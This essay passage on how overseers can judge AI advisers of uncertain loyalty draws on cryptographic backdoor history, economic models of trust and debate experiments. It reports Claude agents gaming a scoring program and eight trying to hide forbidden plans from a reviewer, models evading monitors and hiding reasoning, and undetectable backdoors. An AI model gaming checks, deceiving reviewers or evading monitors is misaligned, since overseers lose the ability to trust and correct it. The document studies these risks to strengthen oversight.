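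Babbush and Neven had urged other research teams to copy Google's approach. Gidney, who discovered the improvement and co-wrote the paper, no longer thinks the approach is worthwhile and would now publish openly. He argues that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem and assures them that it can be solved. The announcement also identifies someone whom a criminal or a government could force to reveal the solution.

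His objections also apply to the unpublished discoveries behind the NSA's warning. Giving a zero-knowledge proof would have required stating what was being proved, and therefore naming the cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI had weakened. Zero-knowledge proofs would not have helped IBM and the NSA with DES either, because the statement to be proved would have revealed the secret attack.

### The gap between the test and what the overseer wants

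A check covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Two circuits can give identical outputs even though one runs hotter, or its running time reveals something about the data. Engineers who care about those properties have to test for them separately.

Gaps in the tests do more harm when the search is automatic. A human designer may avoid a bad idea that the tests would have allowed, but a system like AlphaEvolve keeps whatever scores best. If an evaluator rewards speed and checks accuracy only on ordinary inputs, the search may favour a program that saves time by mishandling rare inputs, even without any intention to deceive.

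The overseer therefore needs to control the test, or at least understand it. Google's engineers were in a strong position with the arithmetic circuit because they already had a circuit that did what they wanted. Readers of Axiom's theorem are in a weaker position because AI wrote the definitions as well as the proof, but they can still read 5,600 lines, which is far easier than checking 43.1 million.

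Trained AI models are much harder to check. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can list the correct response to every input. Testers can only try a sample of inputs, and someone hiding a behaviour could make sure the sample missed it. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find. For some kinds of model, this holds even if the tester can inspect the whole model.

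Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that an overseer can sometimes remove such behaviour without first detecting it, but only when the task has a suitable mathematical structure. This resembles the scrambling step that Felten proposed for Dual_EC_DRBG. Both remedies depend on knowing what the system is supposed to do, which is much harder to specify when an AI system proposes a change to how other AI systems are trained.

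## AI systems that propose changes to how AI is trained and overseen

AI companies already use their models to help build new ones, and part of that work is safety research. Here the overseer is usually the company, and the informed party is an AI system it made. The proposed change might be a training method meant to make a model more honest, or a new way of monitoring it. If the change is faulty and nobody notices, the company may trust a model that it should not.

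### How much AI research AI systems lead

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to make the estimate, so it depends partly on the informed party's assessment of its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power.

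The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% the following April.

These figures cover all of Anthropic's AI research. Two published experiments from 2026 deal with safety research in particular.

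### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem much like the overseer's own. A small, weak AI model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. In the main task, the labels recorded which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers wanted the strong model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels, and scored each method by the share of the gap it closed:

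score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time, a student trained on the teacher's labels that reached 70% would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000.

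A separate program scored the agents on examples whose answers they could not see. But the agents could submit as many times as they liked, and some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the right answer from the change in the score. On a set of programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked and ignored the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers blocked some, the agents found others.

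The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of problem. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming, while the other failed on programming. They also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This raised the score by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they set it up badly.

The researchers could at least understand what the agents had done. Most of the methods were simple, though a few seemed "alien", and checking them took much less time than inventing them would have. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify.

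### Correcting known faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents try to fix ten faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, looked at the score, and tried again.

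For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers 20%. These figures exaggerate the difference because they compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also could not revise their proposals after seeing a score, whereas the agents made about 150 attempts at each fault. The highest of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

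Before training anything, each agent in this experiment had to write a short paper describing its method and its reasons for proposing it. It could not change the paper after seeing the result. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code did what the paper described. A person could therefore read what each method did and why the agent had proposed it. The monitors did not establish that a method worked for the reason the agent gave.

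The test of whether the methods worked was fairly strong because the researchers kept one set of test questions for each fault hidden from the agents. The top method improved on the untrained model in all ten cases. The test for side effects was weaker. Anthropic's summary says the fixes did not degrade the models' general capabilities, but the appendix to the full study reports that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because the test could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues write that the test "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

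In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training. Both figures come from Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents awkward situations for another and a judge model rates the responses. Sonnet 5 spent the 60 hours trying to improve the score on that audit, so its results may not come as close to Anthropic's in real use.

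### When an AI system's reasons are missing

The monitors found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. None of those 39 produced a method that the researchers reported. In most of them, the agent had retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden.

The researchers know about the disguises because the monitor could read the reasoning that current models usually write out before they act. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its reasoning, but it warns that later models' attempts may not.

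In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

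In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. If so, developers may find this ability hard to prevent, because the same improvements make a model more useful.

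An overseer who asks an AI system for its reasons may get no explanation or a false one. An agent that tries 150 methods and keeps the one with the best score may have no explanation for why that method scored best. A model may also have worked out a good reason internally without writing it down, or written an argument that had little to do with its choice. Overseers can partly test an explanation by having a second system rebuild the method from it alone. If the copy performs as well as the original, the explanation contains everything needed to make the method work, though it could still omit a side effect.

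Developers can also train a model to be open. Anthropic uses a constitution, published in January 2026, to train Claude. In it, Anthropic tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, because current models may have flawed values or be mistaken. It also asks Claude to be open with the people it works for about its reasoning and motives, to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and to keep its work on other AI systems understandable to humans. NIST could not give the NSA instructions like these. But Claude may not always follow them, and the agents that tried to mislead the reviewer were Claude models.

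### Can people judge AI safety research?

Both experiments used problems that a program could score. In much of safety research, someone has to decide which dangers to study, whether a test measures the right thing, and whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe.

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate alignment research done by AI systems. People can judge the output, for example by reading a proposed method and looking for mistakes, or they can judge the process that produced it, by studying the AI system's behavior in other situations and its internal workings. AI tools can help people judge outputs, but Carlsmith is unsure how far this can go. He finds it hard to imagine ordinary online workers successfully evaluating new string theory research, even with such help. He proposes using AI systems heavily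 for experimental research, which people can evaluate more easily, and directing much of that research at finding better ways to evaluate everything else.

This is a sensible order of work, but it still requires some judgement that can't be scored, such as noticing when a well-run experiment measures something other than what its designers think it measures.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Someone has to combine the research into an assessment of whether a new model is safe, and many of the tasks behind that assessment are "fuzzy" and hard to supervise. If people cannot recognise errors in those tasks, they could wrongly conclude from a convincing assessment that a dangerous model is safe. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason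 for choosing faults that a benchmark could measure.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, is more worried about the models themselves. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and he fears they are learning to game the grading. The agents that extracted answers from the scoring program gamed their grading on a small scale. If Christiano is right, a rising score in automated safety research could partly reflect more skilful gaming.

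The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *Six thoughts on AI safety* (2025) that an "AI scientist" would not solve AI safety. His doubt has some support. The agents nearly solved the research problem they were given, but when the company tried one of their ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it sold, it found no clear improvement.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In safety research, this would mean that methods for raising scores arrive much faster than good reasons to believe the scores. Chen and colleagues also warn that safety could improve more slowly than capability, because some of the harder faults may appear only when a model works for days at a time, and testing for them could take many long runs.

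AI systems can plainly contribute to solving measurable problems. These writers disagree more about whether people can make enough of the remaining problems measurable in time. Wen and colleagues accept that designing good tests is now the main bottleneck. An overseer who also hands that task to the AI system loses much of the benefit of having a test.

### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an overall assessment of the kind that Bowkis and colleagues discuss. It argues, in eight main claims, that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims that their developer did not intend. Claude's review of the assessment, included in the report, could point out mistakes but adds little assurance, since Claude's trustworthiness is the matter in dispute.

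METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the internal version of the report, including material that Anthropic had withheld from the public. It published its conclusions in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low will therefore weaken as the models improve.

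Examples withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version would probably have overestimated the monitoring.

This was a cleared review, like the Skipjack panel's, and its unfavourable findings make it more credible. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. However, they describe their work as "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on a report Anthropic wrote about itself, whereas the Skipjack reviewers could at least run their own tests on the cipher.

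In November METR published a second assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on much wider access. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Faster competitors could make AI more dangerous, but they would also cost Anthropic money, and an outsider cannot tell which concern mattered more. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions affected its conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

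Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the internal version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but without the withheld estimate readers could not tell whether it meant 1.2 or 1.97. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

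In May, METR had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. METR objected, among other things, that a survey about how people used the models had a sample too small and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would have better evidence, but the public would still have to trust their account of it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is not enough. Financial auditors apply published rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. Publishing everything could help competitors, as Anthropic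 fears. That justifies redacting particular technical details, but it doesn't justify letting the company alone decide what to redact.

### How far the comparison with the NSA holds

The people who evaluated DES could test it only against attacks they knew. Benchmarks for AI systems similarly exist only for faults that somebody has already noticed, and Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare faults may have none. A model that has merely learned to pass the tests may also get the same score as one that behaves well, just as the constants of Dual_EC_DRBG would have looked the same whether or not the NSA had kept the secret number.

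The NSA's motives were easier to work out than an AI model's. The agency publicly acknowledged its two missions, and critics such as Hellman could predict where the missions would conflict. Nobody gave the model a second mission. It may have no aims that conflict with its developer's, or it may have picked up some during training that nobody thought to look for. The overseer therefore has no comparable way to predict which parts of the model's advice to distrust.

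An AI system is much easier to question than the NSA. When ISO's experts asked the NSA's editors whether the agency knew of other attacks on Speck, the editors refused to answer, and the experts had no other way to find out. A company can give a model the same request thousands of times, change one detail, and compare the answers. It can start each session without any memory of the last, so the model cannot keep its answers consistent by remembering what it said. This is also cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. But repetition helps much less if the model can tell that it is being tested, since it may then give the same reassuring answer every time. Anthropic's risk report lists this among its limitations.

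The developer also made the model and can retrain it, which NIST could never do to the NSA. This is the overseer's greatest advantage, but a company that trains away every fault its tests reveal will be left with the faults the tests miss. Cotra notes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has improved a model or only taught it to do well on the tests. Anthropic, as a developer, is also the more knowledgeable party in its dealings with regulators and customers, and it has products to sell and its own reasons for withholding evidence.

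Reputation is also harder to rely on with AI systems. Cryptographers had decades to compare the NSA's advice with what they later discovered, and they were judging the same agency throughout. The agents in the first experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and those in the second on Opus 4.8. A model's good record may be weak evidence of how a successor with different training will behave.

Finally, copies of a model may all make the same mistake. In the experiment on ten faults, Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and looked for cheating afterwards. Another Claude model ran the audits and judged them. Suppose that each reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If three reviewers err independently, all of them will miss it only

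0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of the time. If they share a blind spot, the figure could be as high as 20%. For the same reason, approval by three standards bodies added little assurance about Dual_EC_DRBG. Using models from different developers should help, although they learn from much of the same text. People can also check a random sample of the work themselves.

Shared mistakes matter most when the proposed change affects oversight. Later tests may expose a bad training method, but a monitor with a blind spot will keep approving bad methods. A model that trains its successor could also pass on a fault that neither it nor its monitors detect. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic warned that rare cases of misalignment could build up in this way, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

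## Models and experiments on advice from a party of unknown loyalty

An overseer who cannot find out what an adviser wants still has to accept or refuse the advice. Economists have modelled that decision since the 1980s. More recently, researchers have studied it in experiments with advisers they instructed to mislead.

### The acceptance threshold

Let *G* be what the overseer gains from a good change, *L* what it loses from a bad one, and *p* the probability that the informed party is acting in good faith. Assume for now that refusing costs nothing and that a party in good faith always proposes good changes. Accepting is then worth, on average,

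*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is more than zero only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. It depends only on the stakes, so two overseers who trust an adviser equally can both be right to make opposite decisions if their stakes differ.

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 100, the threshold is 100/110, or about 91%. An overseer who is 90% sure of the party's good faith should refuse, because accepting blind is worth

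0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

Suppose the overseer also has a check that stops 80% of bad changes and passes all the good ones. Only a fifth of the bad changes get through, so accepting whatever passes is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = +7

The threshold falls to 67%. Reassurance about the party's character would help less. Even if it raised *p* from 90% to 95%, accepting without a check would be worth only 4.5.

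The 80% figure has to hold for the bad changes this party would propose. A party that knows how the check works can look for changes it will miss. If the check stops only 10% of the party's bad changes, accepting is worth exactly zero, no better than refusing.

### When refusal has a cost

Refusing can also do harm, for example by leaving cheap phones unencrypted. If refusal costs *R*, the overseer should accept when

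*p* > (*L* − *R*) / (*G* + *L*)

*G* stays at 10 and *L* at 100 throughout the table. The last column shows results with the check described above, including what is lost by keeping the old design whenever the check stops a change.

| Cost of refusing | Threshold without a check | Threshold with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 67% |
| 12 | 80% | 44% |
| 45 | 50% | 17% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

Once refusing costs as much as a bad change, the overseer has nothing to lose by accepting.

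How much the overseer gives up by refusing depends on its next-best option, and with a decent alternative it gives up almost nothing. The informed party has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, as the NSA did when it cited devices that already used Dual_EC_DRBG, so the overseer should estimate it independently. The overseer can also reduce *L*, the loss from accepting a harmful change, as hybrid encryption does.

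### What a good record is worth

Overseers usually estimate *p* from the informed party's record. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Advisers can show they are reliable only through their actions, so they have an incentive to build a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information.

A disloyal adviser also does better to tell the truth while the stakes are low, because lying about a small matter gains little and may end all its future influence. It benefits more from waiting to lie until a decision is important enough to justify risking its reputation.

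Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 a year to an adviser who expects the arrangement to last ten more years, or 50 in total. If the overseer is sure to notice a betrayal, a disloyal adviser will betray only for a gain of more than 50. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is only 5, so any gain of more than 5 is enough. Someone who builds a back door expects nobody to find it, so the fear of losing their reputation is a weak deterrent.

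The overseer can use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly the record supports loyalty. If disloyal advisers lied half the time, ten honest recommendations in a row would multiply the odds of loyalty by 2^10, or 1,024. But if they never lied about small matters, ten honest recommendations on such matters would leave the odds unchanged. A good record is therefore weakest as evidence when the new decision is much bigger than the earlier ones. Passing up a large gain that nobody would have noticed is much better evidence of loyalty, but overseers rarely learn of such cases.

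Sobel also found that as long as an adviser values future trust, the overseer gets good advice whatever the adviser's motives, which helps explain why people can work together for years without binding contracts. An overseer can prolong this period of good advice by splitting a large decision into smaller ones, so that no single betrayal is worth the loss of future trust.

An adviser's track record can mislead even if the adviser never tries to deceive. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI system that recommends one option from a list but may misread the list and overlook some options. In one example, a person prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*. The system's recommendations show that it also ranks *x* above *y*, but they are consistent with its ranking *z* first, second or last. All its recommendations so far may therefore suit the person even though its preferences differ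 from theirs.

Kops and Tsakas prove that an observer can fully work out the system's preferences if the system always correctly understands which lists contain which others. Their results apply equally to human advisers. An overseer who wants to learn from a record should therefore look for choices the adviser has not yet faced, especially those where a disloyal adviser would choose differently from a loyal one.

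### Vague advice and silence

Sometimes the overseer knows how the adviser's interests differ from its own. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the larger the difference, the less precise the adviser can credibly be.

Suppose an overseer must decide how much to spend on a safeguard, from 0 to 100. Only the adviser knows the right amount, and every amount is equally likely. The adviser always wants the overseer to spend 10 more than the right amount. If the overseer believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to each. The overseer would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would add more, and soon the overseer could learn nothing from the figures.

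The adviser can still be believed if it reports only whether the right amount is above or below 30. The overseer then spends 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the right amount is exactly 30, the adviser wants 40, halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no preference between them. It prefers 15 when the right amount is lower and 65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. It cannot credibly be more precise. If it wanted 25 more than the right amount, the overseer could not rely on anything it said.

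In that model the adviser cannot prove its claims. If it could prove them for free, the overseer should assume the worst when it stayed silent, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981. For example, if sellers' products range in quality from 0 to 100 and buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, every seller with a better product will prove its quality. The average among the silent sellers then falls, so the best of those remaining also prove their quality, and this continues until only the worst seller is silent.

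This process stops early when disclosure is costly. If proof costs 20, sellers whose products have a quality below 40 do better to keep quiet, and the average quality of those products is 20. If proof costs 50 or more, no seller discloses, so buyers learn nothing from silence.

The overseer therefore has to ask how much an honest party would have lost by disclosing its reasons. It would have lost a great deal by explaining the S-boxes and almost nothing by explaining the constants of Dual_EC_DRBG.

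### Limiting how much an AI system can affect

An overseer can extend partial trust. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) work out how much influence to give an AI system that may share the overseer's aims or may want to do harm.

In this model, an overseer decides which patients should receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and -1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The overseer knows from past data what share of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. It can let an AI use an attribute of the patients, such as the pattern of their heartbeats. The AI reports how the attribute relates to the need for treatment, and the overseer treats every group in which, according to the report, at least 50% of patients need it.

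An aligned AI tells the truth, while a misaligned one can tell only lies that fit the past data, because the overseer would catch any others. Fudenberg and Liang show that this constraint still leaves the misaligned AI a lot of room to lie.

In the main example, 40% of patients need the treatment, and the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI says so. The overseer treats that whole group and gains 0.4 per patient in the population. At worst, the groups are the same, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the data. The overseer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient in the population.

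Fudenberg and Liang call giving the AI this much scope the "trust point" and giving it no information the "distrust point". At the "hedge point" between them, the overseer reveals an attribute that separates slightly less than 20% of patients from the rest. A misaligned AI can then cause the wrong decision for the small group, but it cannot get the large group treated, because even if it claimed that all the patients who need treatment were in the large group, they would make up slightly less than half of it.

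| Policy | Result if the AI is aligned | Result if it is misaligned | Best choice when the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.4 | −0.6 | below 33% |
| Hedge | +0.2 | −0.2 | 33% to 50% |
| Distrust | 0 | 0 | above 50% |

With a gain of 0.4 and a loss of 0.6, an overseer who could choose only between trust and distrust would need to be 60% sure that the AI was aligned before trusting it. An overseer who could also hedge should begin relying on the AI at 50%, but wait until 67% before relying on it fully.

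When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, the AI has less room to lie and hedging offers no special advantage. The overseer should then trust the AI fully if the chance of misalignment is below 50%, and otherwise reveal nothing to it. An overseer who cannot accept the worst case can still limit the harm. If 30% of patients need treatment and the overseer will tolerate mistreating at most 10%, it can reveal an attribute that singles out no more than 10% of all patients. The AI can't get the other 90% treated, because the overseer knows that too few of them need it.

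When there are several kinds of patient, the overseer should withdraw trust in the AI for one kind at a time. Fudenberg and Liang compare a group in which 65% need treatment with one in which 52% do. By their formula, the overseer should start hedging on the first group when the chance of misalignment reaches about 13%, but on the second only at about 48%. Hedging gives up more in the second group because the AI can then influence treatment for only 4% of the patients, compared with 30% in the first.

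The overseer can do better if it also knows something about the attribute. Suppose no value of the attribute identifies patients who are much less likely than average to need treatment. Then even if a misaligned AI sends the overseer to the wrong patients, some of those treated will need it. If 30% of patients need treatment, an overseer who can choose such an attribute should make some use of the AI even when the chance of misalignment is as high as 71%, although the benefit is very small near that limit.

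The model makes the strong assumptions that its AI is either perfectly loyal or as harmful as possible, that the overseer decides only once, and that damage grows in proportion to the number of patients affected. The last assumption fits a company trying a new encryption method on a tenth of its traffic, but not a faulty AI monitor that lets a dangerous model escape, since a single failure could be enough for the model to get out.

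### Tests that look like real work

Fudenberg and Liang also summarise a 2024 model by Chen and co-authors, in which the overseer tests an AI system without revealing whether a task is real. If the system cannot fully remember earlier tasks and the overseer can run enough tests, the overseer does as well as if it had known from the start which systems were aligned. Some misaligned systems eventually slip and reveal themselves, while others always behave well to avoid discovery, which serves the overseer equally well.

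Running more tests makes rare misbehavior much easier to detect. A system that misbehaves in 1% of tasks has a 99% chance of passing one test but a 0.7% chance of passing 500.

This approach defeats the strategy in Sobel's model, because an adviser who cannot tell which decision is important does not know when to betray. It would not have worked on the NSA, which remembered its earlier advice and knew which standards were real. It also fails with an AI system that can recognise a test.

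### Should advice replace the overseer's own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own opinion after hearing from someone who knows more. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out two positions and applies them to AI systems.

Linda Zagzebski, drawing on Joseph Raz's work on authority, argues that an expert's judgement should replace one's own reasons. The main argument is about track records. If an adviser is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the overseer on 70%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 34% of questions. An overseer that always follows the adviser will be right 90% of the time, but one that goes with its own view in half the disagreements will be right only 80%.

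Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Christoph Jäger hold that people should give expert advice a lot of weight but consider it along with everything else they know. Experts make mistakes and may overlook a reason that a layperson has thought of. People who set aside their own reasons can also become trapped in a community with bad authorities, because they have given up the means of noticing that the authorities are bad. If the expert doesn't explain the advice, people who set aside their own reasons also have no grounds for the conclusion they accept.

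Lange thinks these objections are even stronger for AI systems. An AI system may show no hesitation and give no reasons that a person could examine, while its success in general makes users assume that it has considered everything. He recommends deferring to a system with a well-established advantage unless one of four things is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
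- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

The acceptance threshold is another reason for the overseer to keep its own opinion. In the example above, suppose the question is whether a change is safe, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the outset. If the adviser and the overseer both think the change is safe, the probability that it is safe is about 95%. If the adviser thinks so and the overseer doesn't, the probability is 79%. The adviser is still more likely to be right, so the track-record argument is correct about whom to believe. But with a threshold of 91%, the overseer should accept the change only when they agree, and it can't tell the two cases apart if it discards its own view.

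The track-record argument also assumes that the adviser will be as reliable in the next case as in earlier ones. This is reasonable for an honest expert, but a disloyal adviser in Sobel's model may have a perfect record until the decision that matters. Lange's conditions offer only partial protection because such an adviser shows no bias beforehand, so the overseer's only warning may be a disagreement with a second adviser.

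### Chess with dishonest advisers

In November 2023 Zane, a user of the forum LessWrong, organised a game to see whether a weak chess player could benefit from stronger advisers if some of them were lying. *Deception Chess* describes the first game. A player called Alex faced a computer opponent of intermediate strength, with advice from three considerably stronger players. One was honest and two wanted him to lose, and he did not know which was which. They discussed the moves in a group chat for two and a half hours.

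Alex won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that aphyer, one of the liars, was honest. That adviser had planned to be "almost entirely honest" at first and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the game was over before aphyer had a real chance to. At least once before then, aphyer mentioned a move and Alex played it without asking the other two advisers about it.

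Even Zane, the honest adviser, gave bad advice at one point, recommending a queen move that could have lost the game. To discredit the move, aphyer invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and later analysis showed that the worry was correct. Near the end, Zane suggested a good sacrifice, but it looked so suspicious that Alex refused to play it.

Alex focused on judging the moves and paid less attention to who was lying. He treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal and avoided risky positions even when advisers recommended them. He found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones.

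In a second game, a beginner advised by much stronger players lost. He was short of time and followed a dishonest adviser's suggestion to capture a rook, although the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. His opponent took his queen on the next move. After the game he was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture had lied, and he correctly named the other liar once Zane told him there were two. The honest adviser found it hard to show the beginner why a particular move was better, because the beginner could follow only general arguments.

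Zane organised only two games, too few to show how often people resist bad advice. But the first player won while trusting a liar, and the second lost despite correctly suspecting one, which shows that identifying the liar and making a good decision are separate tasks.

### One adviser or two

A larger group of experiments compares a single AI adviser with two that argue against each other. Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In the usual experiment, a judge chooses between two answers. A lone adviser argues for the answer the researchers assign it, which is wrong half the time. In a debate, the two advisers argue for different answers.

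According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments from 2023 and 2024 found that judges were less accurate with a lone adviser. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 result in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers, so they became less accurate as a lone adviser became more capable.

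*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out two weaknesses in these early results. Debate helped most when the judge could not see the text containing the answer, so part of the benefit may have come from the debaters quoting that text. The lone adviser also had to argue for an assigned answer, even one it would have rejected. This makes the comparison less relevant to advisers who are merely fallible, but an overseer worried about disloyalty is interested in exactly this case, where an adviser argues for a false answer.

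Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical, on factual claims about COVID-19. Participants judged each claim before and after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, in 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one.

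The average for the lone adviser combines large effects in opposite directions. When people began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds. When they began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, 51% did. People could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones, but only to some extent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge exchanges about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Each person saw only one exchange. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several people's answers after a debate, with more weight for those who were more confident, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people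 discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

These are real improvements, but random guessing would have been right half the time. An overseer who needed to be 91% sure could not accept a change based on such a debate. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were somewhat more accurate, with 75% correct, but only 28% of judgements were made with that much confidence.

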